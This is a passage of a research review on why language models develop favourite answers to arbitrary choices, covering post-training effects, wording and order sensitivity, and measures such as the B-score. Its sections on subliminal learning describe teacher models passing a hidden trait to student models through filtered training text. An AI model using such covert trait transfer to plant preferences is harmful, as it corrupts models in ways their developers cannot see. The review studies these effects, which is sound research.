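Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ extends the update a quarter beyond the tuned model. The update covers only supervised fine-tuning for OLMo-2 and all of post-training for Qwen2.5.

| Measure | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, average TV from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
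| OLMo-2, probability of top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, average TV from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

The prompt cannot explain the rise, because only the weights changed. The top answer also became more probable, which shows that the models' answers became more concentrated and that the models did not merely start producing nonsense. The prompt does have some effect, since the tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.459 with the base-style prompt and 0.540 with the chat prompt.

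Other studies disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's answers. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. Both findings can be true if the examples matter more than the method. A model trained on examples moves towards their distribution, and many training questions have a single correct answer.

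Training examples can also give a model a specific favourite. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Nobody seems to have traced a favourite number in the same way.

Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards a single answer. If a training program scores one answer at a time, the average score is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the rest. Variety doesn't raise the score, because no score depends on the model's other answers. Jang and colleagues therefore propose scoring groups of answers together, but they have not tested this.

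### The typicality account

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation based on how people rate text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour text because it is familiar, training on their ratings will make likely answers even more likely.

The argument starts with the reward, the score that training tries to raise. Suppose $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, gives that answer. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

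$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels out. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, and $\alpha$ measures how much raters favour typical text (it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the weight experiment).

Developers usually want a model with a high reward that has not moved too far from the reference model. The standard method maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best solution is known to be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the reward gives

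$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and drops out. Training then raises the reference probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text. This has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of $1/\gamma$.

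Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer 7 as any other number from 1 to 10. The probability of 7 is then 2/11, or 0.18, and each other number has probability 1/11. With $\gamma = 5$, the answer 7 becomes $2^5 = 32$ times as likely as any other number, so its probability rises to 32/41, or 0.78. That is close to the 80% seen in several models, though the exponent of 5 is only an illustration.

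Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

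This is good evidence that more typical answers get higher ratings, but it does not establish how large $\gamma$ is. With $\alpha = 0.57$, a $\gamma$ of 5 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.14, and developers choose different values of $\beta$. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating would not measure, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better answers.

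### Does the account predict the right favourites?

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and renormalising makes the largest one larger but never changes which one is largest. If typicality alone produced the concentration, each tuned model would therefore keep its base model's favourite. For the range 1 to 30, the tuned model keeps it in only three of Ansari's 15 base-tuned pairs: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

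Three matches are no better than chance. Six of the 15 base models and seven of the tuned ones favour 17, so some pairs would match even if the two favourites were unrelated. Shuffling the tuned models' favourites among the base models would produce 3.5 matches on average.

The idea that training sharpens an existing bias fits the shorter ranges better. Most base and tuned models favour 3 when choosing from 1 to 5, and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. Sharpening could also turn the base models' mild avoidance of endpoints into the tuned models' near-total avoidance. It can't explain why tuned models avoid multiples of 10, because base models don't avoid them.

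Near-ties explain some of the changed favourites. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, 15 and 17 both have a probability of about 0.069, so a tiny change could decide which comes first. In Qwen2.5-7B, 22 and 17 are also nearly tied. But near-ties don't explain the change in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose base versions gave 17 about five times the probability it would have if all the numbers were equally likely. Their tuned versions almost never choose it.

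A defender of the account could reply that the formula compares probabilities for the same prompt, whereas Ansari gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models a chat request. This objection is serious because small changes in format can change a favourite. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B favours 12 after the ordinary chat prompt and 15 when its reply already begins with "Answer: ". Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed in their weight experiment, but they report only how concentrated the answers became, not whether the favourite changed.

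Developers often apply preference training to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could change the model's favourite, and preference training could then sharpen the new one. Comparing the model before and after preference training would therefore be a fairer test of preference training's effect than comparing the base model with the finished assistant.

Rewards may also differ between answers. Every number from 1 to 30 is a valid reply, but a rater might think 17 looks more random than 10 and score it higher. The factor $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$ could then change which number the model favours. *Verbalized Sampling* notes that the argument needs only approximately equal rewards, so small differences do not refute it.

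For gemma-3-4b, the difference in reward would have to be large. Its base version gave 5 a probability of 0.060 and 17 a probability of 0.031, while its tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. If the formula describes the whole change, the reward factor must have favoured 17 over 5 by more than 4,000 to 1. A stronger typicality bias would make the required factor larger still, because it would have pushed towards 5. Under the formula, only the unexplained differences in reward can account for the tuned model's preference for 17.

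A typicality bias in ratings also cannot directly explain the concentration that appears before training uses any ratings, as in Mistral-7B and the first stage of OLMo-2. Example answers could carry a similar bias if another tuned model wrote them, but the formula does not describe that route. Typicality is therefore one plausible cause of sharpening, but a poor guide to which number a model will favour in a long range.

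### Changing a favourite inside the network

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, searched for individual neurons, mainly in Qwen3-4B, whose activity changed the number the model chose. A neuron here is a single value that one layer computes and uses to adjust the signal it passes on.

Huang and Liu found one suitable neuron in each of three related Qwen3 models. When they set that neuron to zero while the model picked a number from 1 to 40, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, from 0% to 69% in a later version of that model, and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. They measured this with wordings they had not used to select the neurons. They also tried 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

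In all 18 prompts asking for a number from 1 to 30, increasing the neuron's activity in Qwen3-4B shifted the odds from numbers beginning with 2 towards numbers beginning with 1, typically by a factor of about 1.9. It also shifted the odds from 17 towards 15, typically by a factor of 1.3, so the neuron does not simply represent 17. A shift of that size changes the favourite only when the two numbers already have similar probabilities.

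In one such case, the edit changed the answer from 17 to 15. Qwen3-4B writes these numbers one digit at a time, and Huang and Liu stopped the edit before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 in both runs. The visible text was therefore identical when the model chose the second digit, but stored results from the edited step still influenced it. Replacing some of those stored results, or the output of an attention head that reads them, restored 17. (An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.)

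These experiments show that a small change inside a network can redirect a choice among equally valid answers, but not that one neuron normally creates the favourite. The same search found no single neuron that met the criteria in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B, and on another prompt the edit shifted the probabilities but the answer stayed 17. Huang and Liu studied finished models, so their work doesn't show which stage of training produced the favourite.

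### What remains unexplained

The biggest unanswered question is why a particular model ends up with a particular favourite when choosing from a long range. Tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B favour 14 and 17, which neither the favourites of their base models nor the typicality formula predicts. Differences in reward could produce any favourite, so they don't explain these results unless the rewards themselves are known.

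Ansari suggests that post-training data may contain human habits of number choice, but says nobody can check because the data isn't public for any model in the study. That seems to be wrong for OLMo-2, whose full post-training pipeline is public according to Jang and colleagues. Researchers could search its example answers and preference pairs for number picks, then use the same prompt after each training stage to measure the model's favourite number. If 17 first became the favourite after supervised fine-tuning and was also common in the example answers, the model likely copied it from them. If 17 became the favourite during preference training, researchers could look for the cause in the preferred answers.

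It is also unclear how much training on other tasks affects arbitrary picks. A model trained on thousands of questions with one correct answer might learn to commit to one answer even when many are valid. Removing all number picks from the post-training data would test this. If a favourite number still became dominant, the model could not have copied it from those examples.

Outside researchers cannot make the same comparisons for most leading commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Results from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that greater size does not remove the effect, but that model dates from 2024 and received much less reinforcement learning than current reasoning models.

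## Do the favourites survive changes of wording, order and training?

Post-training usually strengthens a model's tendency to favour one number and changes which number it favours. In Ansari's comparison, only three of 15 tuned models kept their base model's favourite. Users phrase the same request in different ways and list options in different orders, so a favourite that disappeared under those changes would hardly count as a preference. In the most thorough test, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities.

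### Fifty ways to ask the same question

The items were 200 random numbers between 0 and 999, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census, and fictional cities generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blumer and colleagues arranged the items of each kind in a random circle and paired each item with its two neighbours, which gives 200 pairs. They used a language model to produce 50 wordings of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They then showed each model every pair in both orders with all 50 wordings, which gives 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 choices per model for each kind of item.

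The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the option with a given feature beat one with less of it or none. A figure of 50 means the feature made no difference. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and most are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. Qwen was not tested on cities.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
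|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70 | 78 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| Prime number | 64 | 60 | 62 | 73 | 72 |
| Number shown first | 59 | 50 | 63 | 48 | 57 |
| Name more common among 2020 babies | 72 | 75 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Name more common among 1960 babies | 40 | 34 | 42 | 34 | 37 |
| Name starting with a vowel | 76 | 74 | 60 | 74 | 75 |
| Name with more soft "bouba" letters | 60 | 59 | 53 | 62 | 60 |
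| Name shown first | 52 | 51 | 82 | 51 | 57 |
| Longer city name | 43 | 39 | 42 | 41 | – |
| City shown first | 51 | 47 | 51 | 39 | – |

All five models favoured larger numbers and names that are popular with recent parents, and they did so to a similar degree.

Some of the weaker results could be due to chance in the sample. If a model ranked the 200 names by something unrelated to spelling, names starting with a vowel might still happen to rank high and win most of their pairs, even though the model was indifferent to vowels. To see how large such chance effects can be, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items at random, decided every pair by that ranking and recorded how often each feature won. They repeated this 25,000 times.

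By a rough calculation, a feature that separates all 200 pairs should win 42% to 58% of them in 95% of such shuffles. The range is wider for primes and initial vowels, about 35% to 65%, because they separate fewer than a third of the pairs. The results for larger numbers are far outside the range. The results for initial vowels are outside it in every model except Claude, but those for primes are outside it only in GPT-5 Mini and Qwen. The effect in the paper's title is among the weakest. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones, and the study counts letters of each type. Names with more "bouba" letters won 53% to 62% of their pairs, but one of the random rankings gave them 58%.

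Features also overlap. For example, larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums. Blumer and colleagues therefore built extra pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible in the others. In these matched pairs, recent popularity still raised a name's win rate by 25 to 36 percentage points. Being a multiple of 10 raised a number's win rate by 31 to 35 points, but in the original pairs multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it remains unclear whether the models favour or avoid round numbers when choosing between two numbers.

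### Swapping the order

Showing each pair in both orders stops position bias from giving either option an advantage on average. The bias remains, as with the shuffled colours in the first section, and detecting it requires comparing the results from the two orders.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time. Let $s$ be the share of swaps in which the same name won both times, and $f$ the share in which the first-listed name won both times. A name that wins in both orders is listed first in one of them, so

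$$f + \frac{s}{2} = 0.82, \qquad f + s \le 1$$

and therefore $s \le 0.36$. In at least 64% of cases, swapping the two names changed Claude's answer.

The same calculation shows that position bias can hide a strong tendency. When Claude's answer followed position, each name in the pair won once, which pulls every feature's win rate towards 50%. With $s$ at most 0.36, a feature that separates every pair could win at most 68% of the time overall, yet names popular in 2020 won 65%. So in the minority of cases where Claude stuck to one name, it chose the more recent one about nine times in ten. From the table alone, Claude appears to have one of the weakest leanings towards recent names.

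Position bias also varies with the subject. Claude chose the first-listed option 82% of the time for names, 63% for numbers and 51% for cities. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position bias on names and numbers, but chose the second-listed city 61% of the time. Researchers therefore have to swap the order in every experiment, rather than measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later results.

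A model that keeps its preference when the options change places may still choose by position when the question becomes harder. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from 2025, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, the model kept its preference when the options were swapped. Some prompts then set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, mostly because it was following position. Changing the labels or the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of 29 other models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

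### Changing the words

Blumer and colleagues tested whether wording affected 21 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences across numbers, names and cities. It had a detectable effect on all 21 and reversed some. The study collected 400 answers per wording for each kind of item, and the researchers compared the variation between wordings with the variation expected from chance. For example, if the true win rate for larger numbers were 70% whatever the wording, chance would make the results for individual wordings vary with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points.

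The effect is also common in the other models. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and item type, answers differed between wordings by more than noise would explain. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash on numbers and on names. Across the combinations, wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in the answers, and the particular pair accounted for 3% to 42%. For numbers, wording mattered more than the pair in three of the five models.

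Some of the effects of wording make sense. "Which one would you put first?" made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the alphabetically first name or city, or the lowest number. Several other wordings contain words such as "higher" and "greater", as in "greater intrinsic value", which might nudge a model towards the larger number. Most of the effects are harder to explain. Commands such as "Please indicate" seemed to favour the first-listed option, and questions with a phrase inserted in the middle seemed to favour the second. Words of decision or judgement, such as "select" and "endorse", produced stronger leanings than words of taste or feeling.

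Blumer and colleagues also tested whether the answers fitted a single ranking of the items by estimating the smallest share that would have to be reversed to make them all fit. This share is zero for a perfectly consistent model and 50% for one that always takes the first-listed option, because it gives opposite answers when the order of a pair is swapped. In an earlier set of comparisons covering every possible pair, with each comparison settled by a vote across the 50 wordings, the share was 7% for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Individual wordings differed much more. For numbers, the share was about a third when the model was asked which one it would "personally fancy" and 0.2% when it was asked which it would put first. The second question gave the most consistent answers, but the model treated it as a request to sort the numbers, so a consistent ranking does not necessarily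 reflect preference.

### Three kinds of stability

A favourite can be stable in different senses. A model may give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, or keep its answer about the same options when the wording changes. It may also favour the same features, such as larger numbers, under every wording, even though its answers about individual pairs change.

Many models give the same answer when a prompt is repeated, but they would also do so if their default depended entirely on the prompt. Blumer and colleagues found that randomness in decoding had little effect on the average leanings they measured. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 in three of the models, no win rate for numbers or names changed by more than five percentage points.

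Giving the same answer across wordings is a harder test, and a feature's average win rate can't show whether a model passes it. Suppose a model chooses the larger number in 75% of pairs under each of two wordings. If the exceptions under one wording are unrelated to those under the other, the two sets of answers agree on

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

of the pairs. If the exceptions are the same pairs both times, the answers agree completely, and if they never overlap, the agreement is only 50%. A user who rewords a question could therefore get a different answer up to half the time from a model whose leaning towards larger numbers had not changed at all.

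Favoured features are the most promising candidates for preferences, because several of them survive most rewordings. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured city names from mythology and ancient history under nearly every wording, and disfavoured those based on medieval trades. But even a stable feature may appear in only one question format. A model that preferred larger numbers in general should answer close to 100 when asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. Ansari's tuned models almost never picked the top of a range, and GPT-4o's usual answer was 42. Blumer and colleagues tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but asking a model to choose between two options may well bring out habits unrelated to those it shows when picking from a range.

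In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found a similar gap between formats for moral values. They inferred the values of five small open models from short decisions about everyday dilemmas and from long answers that listed arguments in order of importance. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated, and post-training modestly improved the agreement.

### Favourite animals before and after training

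Experiments on "subliminal learning" provide some of the best measurements of how much training can shift a model's favourites. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained "students", fresh copies of the same model, on the rest. The students then named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

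Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The teacher was instructed to love an animal and to paraphrase sentences faithfully. In one version, every sentence was hostile to that animal. A control student learned from paraphrases of the same sentences by a teacher with no special instructions. Gisler and colleagues asked each model 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows the results for the hostile sentences; the last percentages were calculated from the reported gains.

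| | Dolphin | Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.8% | 14.0% |
| Student of the neutral teacher | 34.4% | 13.5% |
| Student of the animal-loving teacher | 52.5% | 26.3% |
| Gain over the neutral teacher's student | 18.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Odds multiplied by | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The eagle-trained student chose eagles 26% of the time, up from 14% before training. Training on the neutral paraphrases left the 14% figure almost unchanged. Without these comparisons, the 26% would not be enough to tell whether the eagle training had worked, because the untrained model already chose dolphins more often than that.

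The choice of measure also matters. Dolphins gained more percentage points, but the odds of eagles rose by a slightly larger factor. If some influence multiplies an option's odds by $k$, its probability changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

Multiplying the odds by $k = 5$ raises an option at 1% to about 5%, one at 30% to 68%, and one at 97% to 99.4%. These are gains of 4, 38 and 2 percentage points, so percentage points can make the same push look small when an option starts near 0% or 100%. Odds can make changes to very rare answers look enormous. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour particular politicians in their replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The share of answers naming Trump rose from 0.06% in the control student to 78%, which multiplies the odds by several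 thousand. An option that started at 50% would have to reach almost 100% to come close to that factor. Reporting the baseline and the final percentage together avoids both problems.

Some favourites are easier to shift than others. Using sentences unrelated to animals, Gisler and colleagues raised the share of answers naming dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and eagles by 11.1, but elephants and wolves by less than three each. The 3.6-point rise for owls could have been due to chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training intended to make it name them more. Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral, hardly changed in any condition.

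Part of the measured change may come from something other than a change in favourites. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen on data from animal-loving teacher models, the share of replies that properly named one animal fell from about 99% to about 50%. A model may also start mentioning an animal everywhere, even when the question isn't about animals. Testing the trained model on such questions would help to separate this from a learned preference.

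People change their favourites too, so a favourite that is easy to change could still be a preference. But none of the sentences about software or microscopes contained a reason to like dolphins, and every sentence in the hostile version contained a reason to dislike them. The student's favourite moved by about the same amount in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with a choice that depends on what dolphins are like.

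### Hints and personas

No one seems to have directly measured how much a user's hint shifts an arbitrary pick. The nearest evidence comes from changes to the system prompt, the instruction a developer places before the conversation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. They used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of that addition. They then asked the trained model for its favourite animal under different system prompts, one of which introduced it as Qwen and another as ChatGPT.

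The table shows how often the answer contained "wolf".

| System prompt during the test | Trained as Qwen, rank 2 | Trained as Qwen, rank 32 | Trained as ChatGPT, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 50.4% | 0.9% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 19.9% | 97.9% |

The training had a large effect only when the test used the same system prompt as the training and the LoRA rank was suitable. With rank 32, replacing "Qwen" and its maker with "ChatGPT" and OpenAI in the system prompt cut the share of wolves from 50% to 20%. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

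The other cells of the table suggest that the system prompt matters even without successful training. When the training and test prompts differed, wolves made up about 1% of answers under the Qwen prompt, 11% to 13% with no prompt and 17% to 20% under the ChatGPT prompt. One sentence about who the assistant is may therefore make a model more than ten times as likely to choose a particular animal. Nief and colleagues compare all their results with a single baseline of 8.9%. If the untrained model varies in the same way, the right baseline for the Qwen prompt is closer to 1%, and the rise to 50.4% is larger than it appears. All of these models had some training on numbers, so a clean test would repeat the questions on the untrained model.

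A researcher could easily test the effect of user hints by asking for a colour in 200 independent calls, repeating the calls with a casual remark such as "I painted my kitchen green last week", and comparing the two distributions. The odds formula suggests that strong favourites will be hard to displace. GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of its picks from 1 to 10, so a hint would have to multiply the odds of a number picked 1% of the time by roughly 100 to make it as common as 7. GPT-5.4's favourite from 1 to 100 had only 11% of the picks, so a much weaker hint could make another number more common.

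### From one version to the next

Developers often replace their models, and a new version may not keep the old one's favourite. In Jang, Kim and Lee's tests, GPT-4o strongly favoured 42 from the range 1 to 100, while the later GPT-5.4 weakly favoured 73. Answers can be very steady within a single version. Parikh found almost no drift in one-word answers between July and the autumn.

In Blumer and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash kept the main leanings of Gemini 2.5 Flash and made several of them stronger. The win rate for larger numbers rose from 70% to 78%, and the win rate for names popular in 1960 fell from 40% to 34%. The tendency to choose the first-listed number disappeared, with its win rate falling from 59% to 50%. Wording accounted for 3.6% of the variation in number choices, down from 10.2% in the older model. A single pair of models can't establish a trend, and Claude Haiku 4.5,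 released only two months before Gemini 3 Flash, had the strongest position bias on names and the largest wording effect on numbers of all five models.

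## How can a preference be told from a habit of answering?

Most favourite answers do not last when the same choice comes up in a new setting. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then put each choice in 30 everyday scenes, such as picking a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation. On average, the models had a strong favourite for 53% of the requests, and only about a quarter of those favourites persisted across the scenes.

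A model may keep naming the same favourite out of habit. A fine-tuned version of OLMo-3-7B answered "monarch" in all 30 direct calls and in 93% of the scenes. But the monarch is one of the best-known butterflies, so a model with no liking for it could easily give the same answers. Researchers have therefore also tested whether a model changes its earlier answers when shown them, and whether its choices among many options fit a single ranking.

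### Showing a model its earlier answers

The B-score compares how often a model gives an answer with and without its earlier answers in view. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, define it for an answer $a$ as

$$B(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{single}}(a)$ is the share of 30 independent calls that return $a$. $P_{\text{multi}}(a)$ is its share in one conversation where the user asks the same question 30 times in a row. If the question listed options, the researchers shuffled them at every turn. They ran the whole procedure ten times for each question.

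When asked to "Generate a random digit between 0 and 9", GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of independent calls. In the long conversation, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. The B-score of 7 is therefore about 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the share of 7s by less, to roughly 40% of 1,000 independent calls.

The B-scores of all the options add up to zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. If the probability of 7 falls by 0.60, the probabilities of the other nine digits must rise by a total of 0.60, or about 0.07 each. Vo and colleagues interpret a negative score as a bias against an option, but the nine digits score below zero here only because 7 had such a high probability in the first distribution.

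The study used four questions on each of nine topics, including digits, names, countries and politics. The table shows the digit questions as examples. It also shows GPT-4o's results for the answer it gave most often in independent calls, averaged over the topics.

| Kind of question | Example | Independent calls | With earlier answers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit between 0 and 9. | 0.77 | 0.29 |
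| Preference or opinion | Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer? | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Easy fact | Which digit is the only even prime number? | Close to 1 | Almost unchanged |

The figure of 0.29 is what perfectly even answers would give. Two of the nine random questions had two options, six had four and one had ten, so an even choice averages

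$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0.25 + 0.1}{9} \approx 0.29$$

Across the eight models in the study, the average B-score of the top answer was 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for preferences. Only Command R+ scored higher for preferences (0.35) than for random choices (0.29). The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command R, Command R+, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and two of Llama 3.1.

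Chance accounts for a small part of these scores, because small samples are often uneven. In 30 calls, an unbiased model choosing among ten digits with equal odds would give its most common digit about 19% of the time, for a B-score of about 0.09. The reported averages are well above that, but a score of 0.1 on a single ten-option question is little evidence of bias.

### Does a score near zero mark a preference?

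Vo and colleagues give two readings of a B-score near zero. The model may be unbiased and choose the answer at a reasonable rate in both settings, or it may give the answer nearly every time because the answer is correct or the model truly prefers it. The score is zero for both 0.1 minus 0.1 and 1.0 minus 1.0, but the two probabilities behind it distinguish these cases. It is harder to tell whether the second pair shows a preference.

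Vo and colleagues' main example is an invitation to vote in the 2024 US presidential election "in a virtual world", with a choice of Trump or Biden. GPT-4o consistently chose Biden, both in independent calls and in a long conversation that included its earlier votes, so the score was zero. When told to choose between the two names at random, it favoured Biden in independent calls but split its answers about evenly in the long conversation. Vo and colleagues conclude that its vote for Biden probably comes from a strong, genuine opinion.

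A model without a stable preference could also repeat an answer because its earlier answers are in the conversation. If a transcript shows an assistant voting for Biden ten times, the eleventh vote will probably be for Biden too, since people seldom reverse a stated opinion a minute later. Earlier turns do influence later answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and did so more often when a conversation had stayed on one topic.

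A model could also score zero by taking no notice of its earlier answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) works out how often a model repeats itself if it draws every answer from the same fixed distribution $q$. Two draws match with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2$$

If a model gives its top answer with probability 0.89, and each answer is independent of the ones before it, the chance that any two answers match is at least 0.79. The model would look consistent in a long conversation even though the conversation had no effect on its answers, and its B-score would be zero for every answer, apart from sampling noise.

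The score doesn't separate preferences from other causes of a steady answer, such as knowledge, a fixed default or agreement with the text so far. This is clearest on easy questions, where a steady answer may not reflect a preference at all. For example, GPT-4o keeps answering 2 when asked for the only even prime number.

When a model spreads its answers across the options, the result is equally ambiguous. Vo and colleagues write that models reduce their own bias without explicit instructions, but the random questions tell the model on every turn to choose at random. A high score with this wording shows that the model can use its earlier answers to follow the instruction, but not that it had no preference. Models produce fairly even lists in a single reply in the same way.

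Vo and colleagues' results suggest that the word "random" matters a great deal. They repeated the test with four models on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, allowing only two answers and not requesting a random choice. The more common answer's share fell from 0.94 in independent calls to 0.77 when the models could see their earlier answers, a much smaller drop than when a random choice was requested.

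Repeating a question may itself lead a model to change its answer, because repetition often means that the last answer was wrong or that the user wants another one. GPT-4o's guesses at hard facts varied much more when it could see its earlier answers. Some of the "preference" questions also invite variety. Two ask for a sentence describing a person, and one of these offers four ethnic groups for the chief executive of a technology company. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept making the executive Asian in independent calls but varied the group within a conversation. A writer asked for 30 such sentences would probably vary the group too, regardless of their views about executives.

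Comparing answers across wordings is more informative than any single score. The comparison can separate a preference from a fixed default only if the model can choose evenly when told to. GPT-4o can do so when it sees its earlier answers, and its top answer then averaged 0.29 under the "random" wording and 0.68 under the preference wording. A default that ignored the instruction would be about equally strong under both. The difference rules out the simplest kind of habit, but a model may still have learned to give one steady answer when asked for a preference and varied answers when asked for a random choice.

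### Controlling what the model can see

A better test would give the model a conversation history written by the researcher. Suppose GPT-4o usually answers "Which digit do you prefer?" with 7. The researcher asks the question after a conversation in which the assistant has answered 7 ten times, and separately after one in which it has answered 3 ten times.

| What produces the answer | After ten 7s | After ten 3s |
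|---|---|---|
| A preference for 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement with earlier answers | 7 | 3 |
| Avoidance of earlier answers | Some other digit | Any digit but 3, often 7 |
| A fixed default of 7 that ignores the history | 7 | 7 |

The conversation full of 3s is more useful because it tests the model's usual answer against the earlier answers it can see. Running both conversations with "prefer", "any will do" and "at random" would also show how much the wording of the request causes the model to spread out its answers. If the model avoided its earlier answers only under "at random", it would probably be following that instruction. The design still cannot distinguish a preference from a fixed default that ignores the history.

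Foster (2026) ran part of this control in *Do Language Models Mix?*. Foster told six models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. Each model made ten such decisions in a row, each in a new conversation. In one version, each prompt listed the model's own earlier choices. The control ran the same sequence without that list. In the version with the list, Foster also told the model that it was making a sequence of decisions under the same instructions.

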